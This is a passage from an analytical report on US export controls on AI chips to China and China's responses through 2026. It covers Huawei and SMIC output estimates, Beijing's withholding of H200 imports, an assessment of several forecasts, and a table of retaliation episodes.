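The right-hand column is also an estimate. Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, so their close agreement on 2025 is weaker confirmation than it looks. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, while Patel and colleagues estimated 653,000.

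McGuire's main conclusion holds despite his uncertainty about the numbers. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of capacity relative to Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's production is therefore about 3.8% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. A forecaster could be wrong about Huawei's chip count by a factor of two and still be right about which company is ahead.

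Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips. The match is slightly less close than it looks, because the new chip in Epoch AI's model needs four stacks of HBM and the 910C needs eight. But they also expected total output to fall, and that was wrong. They had considered slower, ordinary memory as an alternative and judged it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used something like it in a version of the Ascend 950 built for prefill, the stage at which a model reads its input. Prefill requires a lot of calculation but relatively little traffic to and from memory. This version accounts for half of the 1.5 million chips. Besides the 240,000 with Chinese HBM, the remaining 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

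Estimates of Huawei's strength also influenced American policy. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary about press reports on the H200 decision. According to those reports, White House officials had found that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips performed as well as an Nvidia system of 72, and had considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity. If the reports are right, China's domestic chip production helped bring about a second-round response, the loosening of an American control, while its output was still a small fraction of Nvidia's in computing power. McGuire argued that the officials had misread the situation and that Huawei was falling further behind.

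### Huawei, SMIC and CXMT in late 2026

Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market, as geopolitics and the country's push for self-reliance hastened Nvidia's retreat. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that at its annual conference in September, Huawei moved the training version of its next processor forward by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

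SMIC has kept advancing without EUV. SemiAnalysis took apart a chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and found that the process matches the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, but is more complex, less efficient and harder to control. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Patel and colleagues made what they called a conservative forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

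CXMT, China's largest memory maker, matters more for the next two years. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The first increase calls for caution, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. It also reported that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping. Either CXMT is behind the schedule in Epoch AI's model, or Huawei's supplier is not disclosing its production.

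Epoch AI breaks down the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that had only Chinese HBM:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

This gives a total gap of 73 × 2.7, or about 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. The gap only halves because Nvidia's processors improve faster than Huawei's even as the memory shortage eases. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would then produce around a million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI also tests an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

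Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The first AI chip to use the technique should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack better dies. Stacking suits a company under export controls because China is strong in packaging and most of the machines for bonding layers are not on the control lists. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think Huawei will "almost certainly not" catch up by 2030.

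### Whether the controls accelerated the effort

One side in the dispute holds that the controls gave China a reason to build what it would otherwise have bought. A Chinese factory that can buy from Lam Research or Applied Materials has little incentive to try an unproven local machine. When it can no longer buy from them, the local manufacturer gains a customer and the income and operating experience to improve. The ten largest Chinese equipment makers took in $2.2 billion in the first half of 2023, 39% more than a year earlier. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer.

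Others reply that China was already trying as hard as it could before the controls. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and SMIC announced the two Shanghai factories where it makes its advanced chips in 2017, before the ZTE ban. An American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China "was already an eleven" before October 2022. The official belonged to the government that imposed the controls and so had an interest in believing this, but the funding record gives the claim some support.

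Data on equipment sales favour this second view, at least for the October 2022 controls. Chinese suppliers' share of Chinese chipmakers' purchases of deposition equipment, which adds thin layers of material to a wafer, rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that period came before the controls.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A government can already be spending all that its industry can absorb while private companies still prefer foreign suppliers. New controls would then add little to the state's effort but greatly increase companies' demand for Chinese equipment. The disagreement also depends on which controls are meant. The ZTE ban was an American export control, so an effort that began in 2018 is evidence against the importance of the October 2022 rules but for the general claim that controls drive self-supply. The reaction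 to ZTE therefore belongs in *r₀* in a forecast of the October 2022 rules, and in *r* in a forecast of American technology denial as a whole.

Some of the controls have opposing effects on Huawei's sales. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, while the restrictions on HBM and equipment limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026, instead of 300,000, if it had enough HBM for all the dies that China's advanced factories could produce. That is an upper limit, because without any controls many of those customers would have bought from Nvidia.

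### Loose licensing

Fuller offers a third explanation for the phone chip, calling SMIC's success "a direct result of loose licensing". He argues that the United States kept approving exports that its own rules should have stopped. SMIC ordered machines ostensibly for its older factories, even when only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly use them. Other firms, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts. After three weak quarters, Applied Materials and Lam Research sold heavily to China in the third quarter of 2023.

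Some of the rules were also badly written. The original limit for DUV machines covered those that could print details of 45 nanometres or finer, but told exporters to calculate this with a k₁ of 0.35. The formula then gives

0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres,

so the rule did not cover even the best DUV machines, although they can print 38. An earlier rule for SMIC presumed refusal only for items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Since almost any such machine can also make older chips, exporters could truthfully say that theirs was not. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Republican committee chairs in the House complained in September 2023 of the department's "inability to effectively write and enforce" its rules, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023).

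Fuller's claim about licensing after October 2022 relies heavily on one source close to American equipment makers. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips before the October rules existed, so it must already have had a workable set of machines. Licences granted after the rules therefore probably did more to increase production than to make the 7-nanometre breakthrough possible. The licences from 2020 and 2021 fit his explanation better.

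If Fuller is right, analysts who expected the controls to hold China back were forecasting the effect of a policy that Washington announced but did not carry out. In the notation used for forecasts, they had the wrong *a*, and the phone is weak evidence about China's response. Fuller predicted in November 2023 that strict enforcement would eventually push SMIC back to 14 nanometres, while partial enforcement might allow it to keep and somewhat expand its 7-nanometre production. SMIC's progress since then looks more like what he predicted for partial enforcement.

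### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Purchasing records would be the best test of whether controls accelerated self-supply. Let *S* be Chinese suppliers' share, by value, of what Chinese factories spend on a type of equipment. A researcher could compare its growth in controlled types (*c*) with its growth in uncontrolled ones (*u*):

effect = (S_c,after − S_c,before) − (S_u,after − S_u,before).

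Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese suppliers' share rose by 20 percentage points for controlled equipment and by 12 for other equipment. The controls would account for about eight points if both shares would otherwise have grown equally. Existing data are not good enough to make this comparison. Fuller examined a 2023 report by a Chinese investment bank, the source of a widely repeated claim that local suppliers had won almost half of all orders. The report counted machines regardless of price, included only one of SMIC's older factories and left out CXMT.

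Comparing companies' plans from before October 2022 with what they later did would test the claim that China would have done the same anyway. A Chinese securities firm reported in June 2020 that SMIC intended to make 35,000 7-nanometre wafers a month at its newer Shanghai factory, but gave no target date. One industry source told CSIS that actual 7-nanometre capacity in 2023 was about a third of that. Huawei's equipment spending is harder to reconcile with the claim, unless documents show that the company had planned its own factories before the controls.

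Fuller's explanation depends on when the machines on SMIC's 7-nanometre line arrived and under what licences. The Commerce Department and the equipment makers hold much of that information. A rougher test is to compare SMIC with YMTC, a maker of flash memory that the United States placed under much stricter licensing in December 2022. As Fuller's argument would predict, YMTC had to abandon a planned 232-layer product, at least for a time, while SMIC moved ahead. But YMTC soon resumed advanced production with state money, Japanese and Dutch machines and improved Chinese ones, and 2026 has been a record year for it. Its recovery may be weak evidence of what SMIC could have done under the same rules, because YMTC had assigned more than 800 people since 2019 to removing American technology from its supply chain, and because flash memory does not require the most advanced lithography.

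## China's restrictions on buying American chips

A domestic chip industry needs customers as well as subsidies, and a government can provide those customers by keeping foreign chips out. China has done this even when the United States was willing to sell. Its policy can therefore also make forecasts about looser American controls less accurate, since an American licence does not oblige anyone in China to buy.

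### Micron in 2023

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a security review of the American memory maker Micron. Japan announced restrictions on chipmaking equipment the same day. On 21 May the regulator said Micron's products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. This infrastructure includes important networks in telecommunications, energy, transport and finance. The regulator did not publish the flaws it said it had found.

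That June, Micron told investors that customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of that revenue was at risk. The amount at risk was about an eighth of its worldwide revenue, or roughly $1.9 billion in that financial year. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered.

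Jeff Moon argued in 2022 that a boycott of American chip companies would deprive China of chips it needed. Micron was an exception because Samsung and SK Hynix sold the same kinds of memory, so China could punish Micron with little harm to itself. China waited two more years before taking similar steps against Nvidia, whose processors were much harder to replace.

### The H20 in 2025

On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the same Chinese regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of controlling or spying on it. Nvidia denied this. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. By December, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), regulators had banned imports of both the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had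 weakened to comply with American rules.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025. In August it told investors that it could ship $2–5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold only about $50 million, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

### The H200 from December 2025

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 also has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

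The think tank's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the American rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to one million chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the cap at 890,000.

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips, but Chinese customs told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to Reuters reporting cited in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty*. Later in January, Beijing approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported. Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips* reported that the AI company DeepSeek had also received approval,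 but that the authorities were still settling the conditions and Nvidia had yet to receive any orders from these companies under the approvals.

Washington had licensed chip sales to about ten Chinese companies by May, but in mid-July the American official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a very limited number of chips had arrived, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, half of what Beijing had approved in January. For inference, or running trained models, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

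In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase. The US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted most of them to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

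By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. The chips piled up despite demand on the mainland, where a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

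The number of chips delivered, *N*, could not exceed the lowest of four amounts:

N ≤ min(W, B, D, M).

Washington licensed at most about a million chips, Chinese companies ordered more than two million, and Nvidia made at least 600,000 for them. If the July report was right, Beijing approved fewer than 200,000, so Beijing's decision set the limit on purchases.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had lost its chief executive the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of its sales to China. The halt may have had American causes, so it is not evidence that China added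 a further restriction.

### The Institute for Progress forecast

The Institute for Progress published its forecast on 7 December 2025, shortly before the H200 decision became public. It compared how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026. It estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China with no exports and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales.

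Part of each range comes from the number formats that chips use. An AI chip can calculate faster if it stores each number in fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. Nvidia's B300, the leading chip of its newer Blackwell generation, performs three times as many operations per second in a 4-bit format (FP4) as in an 8-bit one (FP8). The H200 and Huawei's chips cannot calculate in 4 bits. The think tank assumed that about 70% of American compute could benefit, which would multiply the American total by

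0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4.

That is roughly the difference between 21 and 49. The forecast's detailed results separate the two cases and give 1.3 as the lowest figure, while the summary gives 1.2.

| Format that AI companies use | US advantage, no exports or smuggling | US advantage, unrestricted H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 21 times | 4.0 to 1.3 times |
| FP4 | 49 times | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

The remaining range, for example from 4.0 to 1.3, depends on how much China buys and whether chipmakers divert supply from American customers. The think tank worked through nine scenarios. It assumed China would spend as much as in an earlier study of Blackwell exports but get only 70% as much compute, because the H200 is less cost-effective for training. It added Chinese government subsidies of up to $15 billion and some smuggled Blackwell chips.

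These assumptions imply very large purchases. If China's compute without imports is 1 and America's is 21, an advantage of 4.0 requires a Chinese total of 21 / 4.0, or about 5.3. China would have to import more than four times what it would otherwise have. An advantage of 1.3 requires a total of about 16. (Both calculations ignore diverted supply, so they somewhat overstate the imports needed.)

The think tank mentioned China's bans on the H20 and RTX 6000D in its forecast, and expected Beijing to reserve some demand for domestic chips. But it expected Chinese companies to keep buying the H200 in volume, because China had no chip as good and "has imposed no restrictions" on it. The companies did want the H200, and ordered more than two million. The think tank's mistake was to infer from their demand that the government would let the chips in. In the notation used for forecasts, it worked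 out *E[Y | a, r₀]* for a looser *a*, where *r₀* means that China places no limits on imports.

Supporters of sales also assumed that Beijing would let Chinese developers have the chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Opponents expected exports to strengthen Chinese AI and supporters expected them to preserve American influence, but neither would happen on a large scale if the chips stayed in Hong Kong.

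### The estimate on The Substrate

In a 2026 post on The Substrate, Erich Grunewald estimated China's legal AI chip imports at 230,000 B300-equivalents, a unit that counts different AI chips by their capacity relative to a B300. His 90% interval of 0 to 300,000 allowed for the possibility that Beijing would block the imports.

Grunewald's estimate is more useful to a policymaker than the Institute for Progress forecast because it covers what China might do as well as what Washington had permitted. The Institute for Progress forecast describes what would happen if Chinese companies could buy freely, so readers have to estimate separately how likely that is. The lower end of Grunewald's interval is zero, so American permission might add nothing to China's compute. If the interval leaves 5% of the probability on each side, it implies at least a 5% chance of no legal imports.

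It also has an unusual shape, with the central estimate close to the top. This would make sense if Beijing were likely either to let most of the chips in or to let in almost none. A forecast of that kind is clearer still when it gives the probability of a block separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance of a complete block and that imports would otherwise be 280,000. The expected amount is

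0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 280,000 = 210,000.

A reader who thinks the chance of a block is 60% can substitute that number and get 112,000, but only if the forecast shows the inputs behind its final figure.

### Comparing the forecasts with deliveries

There is no public count of H200 deliveries, but they can be roughly estimated in two ways. If "several" companies means three to five, and each received about 10,000 chips, the mainland received 30,000 to 50,000. An estimate from Nvidia's revenue is higher. Kress said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips. Some of those may have stayed in Hong Kong, which could explain the difference.

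According to the Institute for Progress, an H200 has about 0.4 times the FP8 processing power of a B300, so deliveries of 50,000 to 96,000 H200s equal about 20,000 to 38,000 B300-equivalents. That is within Grunewald's interval but no more than about a sixth of his central estimate. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal about 240,000 B300-equivalents, almost exactly what he expected. He seems to have estimated the supply well but been too optimistic about Chinese approval.

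If a chip counts as imported once it reaches Hong Kong, Grunewald was nearly right. American licensing rules for the H20 did treat Hong Kong the same way as mainland China, as Caixin notes, but chips in storage should not count when judging China's AI capability.

The comparison also leaves out weaker chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American limits, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If each had only as much processing power as an H20, three million would equal about 178,000 B300-equivalents. Beijing could block these orders too, but if the cards arrive, they could add several times as much compute as the H200s that have reached the mainland.

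The Institute for Progress forecast is harder to check because nobody has observed unrestricted sales, but the H200 deliveries can show which of its cases 2026 resembled more. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so 50,000 to 96,000 of them would add only 6% to 11% to the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. That would reduce a 21-fold American advantage to 19- or 20-fold. The no-export case was therefore the better guide to H200s in 2026, even though Washington had allowed their export.

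The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's forecast has the same weakness. It calculated that exports at the 890,000 cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. The United States set that cap, and deliveries were at most about a ninth of it.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

Most of the evidence fits the explanation that China is protecting its domestic chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* reports that the Chinese government considers domestic processors a match for the H20 and RTX 6000D, the two chips it banned outright. The government let in some H200s, which Chinese companies cannot yet replace, and reportedly reserved them for training. Chinese suppliers were to get priority for inference, where their chips are more competitive.

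H200 imports would take few sales from Huawei now, because it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. The Institute for Progress relied on this point when it argued that exports would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese production. But protection may still help Huawei even in a year when it sells everything it makes, because customers also help a chipmaker improve its software. Companies that can get Nvidia's chips have little reason to rewrite their programs for Huawei's and report the faults they find. The think tank itself notes that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei chips, and that this caused a training run to fail.

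Chinese officials have also cited security. The regulator asked about a backdoor that could be used for spying or remote control, and American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips gave this fear some basis. The fear alone does not explain the H200 policy very well. A government that believed the chips were compromised would be unlikely to give 10,000 of them to each of its leading internet companies, though it might still keep them out of government networks.

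Fear of dependence is a more convincing explanation for the restrictions. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate in which many accept that imported chips are useful but worry that Washington can cut them off at will. They had good reason to worry, since the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision within months. Nvidia's halt in November 2026, whatever its cause, will have strengthened this worry, because a Chinese company that had planned its data centres around the H200 would have lost its supplier less than a year after sales became legal.

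The evidence for bargaining is weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued in February that Beijing keeps strategic leverage by approving imports selectively. Withholding approval hurts Nvidia, giving it a reason to lobby Washington for permission to sell something better. If this were the main motive, approvals should follow American concessions. The January approval fits, since it came about two weeks after the new American rule, but the small deliveries in August had no such obvious trigger. Goel (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, gives a simpler reason for the August deliveries, that Beijing wanted its leading AI companies to keep up with their American rivals.

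All of these motives could operate at once, and different parts of the government may hold different views. Each motive implies a different forecast. If China mainly wants to protect its own chipmakers, it should admit fewer foreign chips as Huawei's output grows. If it mainly fears dependence, another American licence will change little unless Chinese buyers believe it will last. If it is bargaining, it may suddenly approve large imports as part of a wider deal.

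The RTX Pro 5500 orders can help distinguish between some of these explanations. Chinese companies can replace weaker chips most easily, so a government concerned mainly with protecting its chipmakers should block most of the three million cards. Letting them in while 600,000 better chips wait in Hong Kong would suggest that Beijing is more worried about relying on American chips to train its most advanced models, or is holding out for something in return.

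## When China has retaliated and when it has held back

Both governments added restrictions in 2026 despite the trade truce of October 2025. China answered American measures in June and August with its own. In November, Washington moved to limit the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures but announced none in the following two weeks.

### The Pentagon's blacklist in June

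In early June 2026, the Pentagon added dozens of Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of companies it says support China's military. On 22 June, China's Ministry of Commerce put ten American companies on its export control list. Chinese exporters may no longer send them dual-use goods, and nobody in a third country may transfer Chinese-origin dual-use goods to them. The same day, China's finance ministry barred government agencies from buying products from 46 American companies.

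The immediate damage was probably small. Kok (2026) noted in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* that the 46 included some subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which US law already bars from selling weapons to China. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore said the ten companies relied little on China. Nvidia and the other big chipmakers were not among the targets.

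The two most important of the ten are MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, both partly owned by the US government. USA Rare Earth is developing a mine in Texas, due to open in 2028, and a magnet factory in Oklahoma. Few companies outside China sell refining equipment, so the ban could slow both companies' expansion if they still need Chinese machinery.

Analysts disagreed about how serious this was. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told Kok that the response was "calibrated", because China found it hard not to respond but did not want to seem severely escalatory. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, called it one of the most significant escalations since the truce. Loh seems right about the likely damage, but Seth had a point about the ban's legal reach, since it applies to sellers anywhere in the world.

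Earlier that month, China had not retaliated against a US chip control. On 4 June, a reporter asked the commerce ministry about a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry. The spokesperson urged Washington to correct its practices and mentioned no countermeasure, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

### Drones, inspections and printers in August

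The next dispute involved two American agencies with no role in chip controls. Since the Busan meeting, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had restricted Chinese telecommunications operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers and submarine cables. It then restricted imports of advanced robotics equipment and power inverters. On 31 July, a day after the two governments' trade negotiators held a video call, the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to a list concerned with forced labour in Xinjiang. China's commerce ministry complained about the timing, among other things, in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

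China responded on 5 August. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) describes most of the package:

- Officials would review every export of drones, their key components and related technology to the United States case by case.
- Six American entities that China accused of supporting the Xinjiang sanctions could no longer deal with Chinese organisations or individuals.
- American certification agencies would stop carrying out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certification.
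- The government would open a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers.

Only the drone reviews in the package are a counter-control. Much of the package copied the American measures. China responded to action on drones with its own drone measures, to action on laboratories with measures on inspectors, and to a Xinjiang list with a Xinjiang list of its own. The ministry called its response "generally restrained" and promised further countermeasures if Washington introduced new restrictions.

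### The remote-access rule

Washington introduced a much larger restriction three months later. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, a gap in the controls that Rasser and Wolf had pointed out in 2022. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), the Institute for Progress had forecast that these rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

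BIS announced its rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned from there. The rule measures this in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, which works out at

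12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred chips, but a company training a leading model needs far more. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule counts those centres together. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns and later turns over to Chinese customers.

The rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is an American company. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an order from a designer without American approval is not for a restricted AI chip. Some South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers halted certain shipments to Chinese buyers after the announcement, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

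Much of the rule's effect will come later. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January. How much compute China loses will depend on which licences BIS grants and how closely it monitors data centres.

### China's response in November

On 17 November China's foreign ministry called the US rule economic coercion and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week.

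China could then have retaliated without announcing anything new. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to end on 27 November, after which the ban would have returned automatically. On 24 November the ministry instead extended the suspension. Some reports said the extension would last "through 2027", but the ministry's notice covers only 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) confirms.

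The extension left much of the control system in place. It covers only the second clause of the December 2024 order, which deals with the minerals. The first clause, which bans dual-use exports to American military users, still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters of the minerals also still need licences. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted both the military ban and the licence requirement in a Voice of America report carried in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

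The extension may not have been a response to the chip rule. By the time China announced it, President Trump had pressed Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a strong supporter of chip sales to China, as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early as a message to Trump. If officials made the plan before 15 November, the extension shows at most that the new rule did not change their minds.

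China has remained cautious since then. On 25 November the United States proposed new tariffs over alleged excess manufacturing capacity, with a 20% rate for China. China's commerce ministry objected and reserved the right to act. In the same briefing, its spokesperson asked Washington to speed up a separate arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

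Five days later, three parts of the US government warned businesses about laws that China had passed in 2026. The ministry called the laws defensive in its reply, published in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国发布中国商业风险提示答记者问* (2026). It complained of more than 20 FCC measures since Busan, the remote-access rule, Treasury sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up and wider limits on American investment in China. It announced no countermeasure to any of them.

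### The episodes compared

The table lists these events with the earlier ones and shows the delay from the American or allied announcement to China's first response. "None visible" in the last column means no related American concession soon followed.

| Trigger | Delay | China's response | Breadth | Damage | Reversed? | Effect on US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | – | No counter-control for nine months; WTO case and slower merger approvals | American chip companies | Delayed mergers | – | None visible |
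| Japanese equipment controls, March 2023 | Same day | Review of Micron, then a limited purchasing ban | One company | An eighth of Micron's revenue at risk | No | None visible |
| Dutch and Japanese agreement to join the controls, early 2023 | About 4 months | Gallium and germanium licences | All countries; US and Dutch shipments stopped | Higher prices | No | None visible |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | 3 days | Graphite licences | All countries | Unclear | No | None visible |
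| Chip controls, December 2024 | 1 day | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Higher prices; American gallium use steady | Suspended November 2025 | None visible |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | 2 days | Licences for seven rare earths | All countries | Some car plants stopped | No | Helped bring concessions in June |
| Guidance on Huawei chips, May 2025 | Days | Halt in rare-earth exports (link uncertain) | All countries | Worse magnet shortage | Eased from June 2025 | New restrictions, then their withdrawal |
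| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Weeks | Pressure not to buy, then an import ban | Two Nvidia chips | H20 sales to China nearly ended | No | H200 allowed in December; link unclear |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | 10 days | October rare-earth package | Worldwide, including foreign-made goods | Broadest rules never took effect | Suspended November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Weeks | Most imports withheld | One Nvidia chip | 600,000 chips in storage | Partly | None visible |
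| Chip "loopholes" closed, by June 2026 | – | Protest only | – | None | – | None visible |
| Pentagon blacklist, June 2026 | Within 3 weeks | Export ban on 10 firms; procurement ban on 46 | Named American firms | Little expected | None reported | None visible |
| FCC and forced-labour measures, to July 2026 | 5 days after the last | Drone export reviews and other measures | United States | Unclear | None reported | None visible |
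| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | – | Threat only; mineral ban still suspended | – | None | – | None visible |
| Proposed tariffs, November 2026 | – | Protest only | – | None | – | None visible |

China's two refusals to buy Nvidia chips followed American concessions, so they were not retaliation for a new restriction, although bargaining may have been one motive. Among the other episodes, only those involving rare earths led to visible American concessions. China took nine months to announce its first mineral control, but since October 2023 any response has come within three weeks.

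### Proportion and cost

Proportionality predicts the form of China's responses in the summer of 2026 well, but it does not predict whether China will respond. China answered a blacklist with a blacklist and drone restrictions with drone restrictions. It answered the remote-access rule only with statements, although that rule threatens far more of its AI capacity than the Pentagon's register does. In 2025, China answered the Affiliates Rule with rules on goods made in other countries. Chinese officials may have seen that as proportionate, but even if they did, an outsider could not have predicted the scale of the response.

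The harm China would do to itself explains its choice of targets better. China banned some purchases from Micron when it could buy similar memory from South Korea. In June 2026 it punished companies that bought little from China or sold little to it. Both cases fit Jeff Moon's 2022 argument that China would avoid hurting itself.

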